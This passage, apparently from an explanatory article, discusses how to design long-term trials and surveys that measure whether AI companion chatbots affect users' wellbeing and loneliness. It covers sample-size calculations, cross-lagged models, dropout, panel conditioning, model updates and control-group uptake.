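| One year | 0.625 | 0.8 | 1,330 |
| Two years | 2.5 | 0.2 | 390 |

In a short study, nearly all the difficulty comes from noise. Surveying people every day for four weeks would reduce the number of participants needed to about 53,000 per group, but only if each day's error were independent of the previous day's. If Ana has flu for a week, all her scores that week will be too low, so seven scores will give researchers little more information than one.

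Lengthening a study usually helps more than adding surveys. Brandmaier, Lindenberger and McCormick (2024), in *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change*, give the example of a study of ageing in Berlin that surveyed people six times over 13 years. With five surveys, it would have needed to last only 12 days longer to measure differences between people's rates of change equally well.

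Grouping the surveys at the start and end of the trial also reduces the number of people needed. By the formula, a one-year trial needs about 1,200 people per group with six equally spaced surveys, but about 600 with three in the first fortnight and three in the last. A week of random prompts at each end would have a similar advantage, though researchers would learn nothing about what happened in between.

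Better questionnaires can also reduce noise. In *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* (2025), total scores on a five-item scale correlated at 0.66 over six years, and each individual item was less stable than the total. If a longer scale halved the error variance, the one-year trial would need about 700 people per group instead of 1,330.

Extending a study helps less when people's slopes differ a lot. In Zhao and Edland's example of an Alzheimer's trial, patients decline at very different rates, so extending the trial from 18 to 24 months only reduces the number of patients needed per group from 360 to 296. They also warn that a treatment can make slopes vary more, because people respond to it differently. A companion might help Ben and harm Ana, so researchers who estimate σ_b² from people without a companion could recruit too few participants.

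### When wellbeing doesn't follow a straight line

The formula assumes that change is linear, that errors are independent and that nobody drops out. The first assumption could easily be wrong, because a companion might help initially and do harm later. Suppose it raises wellbeing by 0.05 SD as soon as people get it, then lowers it by 0.1 SD a year. In a one-year trial with surveys every three months, the differences between the groups would be 0, 0.025, 0, −0.025 and −0.05 SD. A straight line fitted to these points falls by only 0.06 SD a year. With 1,330 people per group, the trial would detect this about 39% of the time instead of 80%.

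Morgan, White and Frost (2023), in *How important is the linearity assumption in a sample size calculation*, simulated trials in which the treatment effect did not grow in proportion to time. They found that the chance of detecting the effect could be far from the planned value. Estimating a separate effect at each survey is safer but needs more people.

Differential recalibration is a bias, so adding participants would not remove it. If companion users also became 0.1 SD more generous in their grading each year, even a trial with 212,000 people per group would produce a very precise estimate of zero effect. A longer trial may increase the bias, because the two groups' standards have more time to drift apart.

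### Two surveys that lasted a year

Studies called "longitudinal" vary widely in length. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 AI companion users talk to a new chatbot once a week for four weeks. That was long enough to see people's views of the new chatbot become more like their views of their own companions, but much too short to detect a slow loss.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for a year. Every four months, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversations or advice on life decisions, and answered one question about how emotionally isolated they had felt. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people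 who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later.

Only the first of these results held with a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the broader measure reflects a stable self-image, which a chatbot would be unlikely to change.

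However, the broader measure can detect a loss. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people's sense of connection tended to be lower four months after a break-up. So chatbots may have no effect on sense of connection, or an effect too small for this study to find. The isolation result could also come partly from recalibration, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

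Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether people used them for companionship, and how much people told the chatbots about themselves. After adjusting for starting wellbeing and later use, they found no significant direct association between any of these measures at the first survey and wellbeing at the second.

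They did find two small indirect associations. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and intensive use at that point went with lower wellbeing. Through this route, someone whose initial use was 1 SD more intensive had wellbeing about 0.03 SD lower at the end. Heavier use at the second survey also went with less in-person time with others, which went with lower wellbeing. This second route accounted for about 0.02 SD.

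### Which came first?

Researchers often use a cross-lagged panel model to find out whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the other way round. If L is loneliness, C is chatbot use and the small numbers show which survey they come from, the model is

L₂ = a·L₁ + b·C₁ + error

C₂ = c·C₁ + d·L₁ + error

The coefficient b shows whether, among people who were equally lonely in the first survey, the heavier chatbot users were lonelier in the second. The coefficient d shows whether, among people who started with the same level of use, the lonelier ones later used chatbots more.

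Stable differences between people can make b misleading, because adjusting for one noisy starting score removes only part of them, as in the ChatGPT trial. If shyness makes Ben both lonelier than most people and keener on chatbots, his heavy use will predict later loneliness even if it has no effect on him. *Inconclusive prospective associations between maternal emotional expressiveness and children's callous-unemotional traits* (2026) gives an example in which a common cause alone produces a cross-lagged effect of 0.33. We would get that figure if chatbot use in the first survey and loneliness in both surveys all correlated with each other at 0.5:

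b = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5²) = 0.33

*The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* tested the model on randomly chosen pairs of correlated variables from a large longitudinal study and found the result stated in its title. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, recommends models that allow for stable traits. A popular one, the random-intercept model, estimates each person's usual level and analyzes departures from it. It can test whether Ben is lonelier than usual after using chatbots more than usual. Such models typically need more than two surveys, as *Unmasking artifactual links* explains. Folk and Dunn had four, but Zhang and colleagues had only two.

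Other researchers, such as those replying to Lucas in *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, object to using the random-intercept model everywhere. One of their main arguments, according to Hamaker (2023) in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, is that many psychological theories concern long-lasting differences between people. This matters for slow losses because the model would treat any loneliness that built up before the study as part of Ana's usual level.

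Rohrer and Murayama (2023) advise researchers to decide exactly which effect they want to estimate before choosing a statistical model, because an association within one person, like one between people, is not automatically causal.

The results also depend on the time between surveys. If a lonely evening leads to a long chat the same night, surveys four months apart won't show which came first. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied the random-intercept model to 1,923 older Dutch adults surveyed about every three years. More social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness at the next survey, and the number of people participants were often in touch with did not explain the link. With gaps that long, contact could have fallen and recovered between two surveys.

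Zhang and colleagues' second route is also weak because they measured in-person contact only in the final survey, along with wellbeing. Suppose Ana spent so much time with a chatbot in the spring that she saw less of her friends, and by December she was unhappy. Or suppose she became depressed in November, stopped going out and turned to the chatbot for company. In both cases, the December survey would record heavy use, little contact and low wellbeing.

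To test how far their results depended on measuring use at the end, the researchers replaced use at the second survey with a weighted mix of use at both surveys. The association between use and lower wellbeing remained, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier survey. This would happen if unhappiness leads people to use chatbots more, but also if recent use does the most harm.

With three surveys, researchers can measure use in the first, contact in the second and wellbeing in the third. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (2026) used this kind of design. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the first survey were more socially anxious in the second, and more anxious students were lonelier in the third. The study still describes these links as predictive, not causal, because something else could have affected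 all three.

### Who stays in the study

Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants, mostly because people had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them. More than nine in ten of the roughly 480 people still on the site completed the second survey. Keeping participants' own contact details might therefore have prevented much of the loss.

Happier people and more intensive chatbot users were more likely to drop out. Other things being equal, someone who was 1 SD happier than average at the start had about 27% lower odds of returning, and someone who used chatbots 1 SD more intensively had about 37% lower odds. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second, but some of this apparent fall comes from happier people leaving. The researchers corrected their main results for the predictors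 of dropout they had measured, but they accept that unmeasured predictors could still bias the results.

In other studies, unhappier people may be more likely to leave. Wooden and Li, in *Panel Conditioning and Subjective Well-being*, suggest that Australians with poor mental health were more likely to drop out of a national panel survey. Suppose 10% of companion users leave a trial, and they are 1 SD unhappier than the average user. Average wellbeing among those who remain will be about 0.11 SD too high, enough to hide a year's loss of 0.1 SD. Recruiting more people at the start would restore the sample size but leave this error unchanged.

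Surveys in the middle of a study are useful when some participants drop out, even though they add little precision when everyone stays. Brandmaier and colleagues point out that researchers can still use the answers of people who return halfway through and then leave. Those answers can also show whether people's wellbeing was declining before they left.

### Answering the same questions for years

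Answering the same questions repeatedly can change people's answers over years as well as days, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. In the Australian panel, average life satisfaction fell by 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 10 between people's first and tenth interviews. The share who rated their satisfaction 10 nearly halved, from 19.3% to 10.2%. Wooden and Li also cite a German estimate that average satisfaction fell by about 0.6 points between the first interview and the sixth or later ones. Without a control group, researchers studying chatbot users could mistake such a fall for harm caused by the chatbot.

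Random assignment cancels an average shift that both groups share, but answers may also become less spread out. In the Australian data, the standard deviation of life satisfaction was up to 13.8% smaller in later interviews. If people were answering more carefully, there would be less noise and effects would be easier to detect, but if they were avoiding the ends of the scale, real differences between the groups would shrink too.

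To measure panel conditioning, researchers can add a refreshment sample of new people each year and compare their first answers with those of experienced participants. But some people have already dropped out of the experienced group, so the two groups may differ in other ways. *Stable Traits but Unstable Measures?* (Van Landeghem, 2019) used a better comparison from a large UK household survey. To spread the work, the organisers had randomly split the sample into 24 groups and interviewed one new group each month for two years. In 2010, half the groups were therefore answering for the first time and half for the second. The comparison confirmed that survey experience affects life satisfaction scores.

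A trial can also ask each person to answer fewer surveys. In a design called planned missing data, everyone could complete the first and last surveys, plus one of the three in between. Because the researchers choose that survey at random, the gaps don't depend on how people feel. Even dropping all three middle surveys would increase the one-year trial only from 1,330 to about 1,650 people per group, and would halve the number of completed questionnaires it needs.

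### When the product changes

Model updates are a particular problem in long studies. If everyone starts in January and wellbeing falls in September, researchers can't tell whether nine months of use or a new model released that month caused the fall.

Randomly staggered starts would help separate the effect of the new model from the effect of longer use. Suppose one group gets the companion in January, another in April and a third in July, while a control group goes without. If the new model caused the loss, all three groups should get worse relative to the control group in September. If the loss builds up with use, the January group should be worst off throughout. Participants in the Character.AI study also joined at different times over about a year, but the researchers did not assign their starting dates at random.

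*Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (2026) describes a trial in Japan in which 36 lonely older people were due to get a talking robot immediately and 37 after a waiting period. Promising the control group the product later may make recruitment easier, but the comparison with people who have no robot ends once that group gets theirs. A trial measuring the effect of a year's use would therefore need the control group to wait at least a year.

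Researchers could also run a fixed version of an open model themselves, as Kirk and colleagues did for a month. But after two years, participants might find it dated compared with newer chatbots, and results for an old model might not apply to its successors.

### When the control group starts using AI

Over a year, many people in a control group may start using chatbots on their own. Hedrih reports that 26% to 30% of Folk and Dunn's participants were using them socially at each survey. If 30% of a control group used chatbots throughout a trial and everyone in the treated group used the companion, the difference in use would be 70 percentage points. Assuming any chatbot has the same effect, a true loss of 0.1 SD a year would appear as 0.07 SD, and the trial would need about 2,700 people per group instead of 1,330.

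Researchers should compare everyone by the group they were originally assigned to, including people in the control group who took up chatbots. If lonely people are more likely to take up chatbots, as Folk and Dunn's results suggest, excluding them would make the control group look less lonely than it was. Researchers can then divide the difference between the groups by 0.7 to estimate the effect of using a chatbot.

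Companies could avoid part of this problem with long-run holdout groups. When a company adds a feature, such as letting a companion remember past conversations or send the first message, it could withhold the feature from a small random share of users for a year or more. Those users couldn't turn the feature on themselves, although they could switch to a rival app that has it.

The holdout group can be small if the comparison group is large. With the same assumptions as before, about 730 people in the holdout group and 7,300 other users would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 SD a year. A single feature probably has a smaller effect than the whole product, and to detect a difference of 0.05 SD a year, the company would need four times as many people in each group. The holdout would measure only what the feature adds, because both groups would still have the companion.
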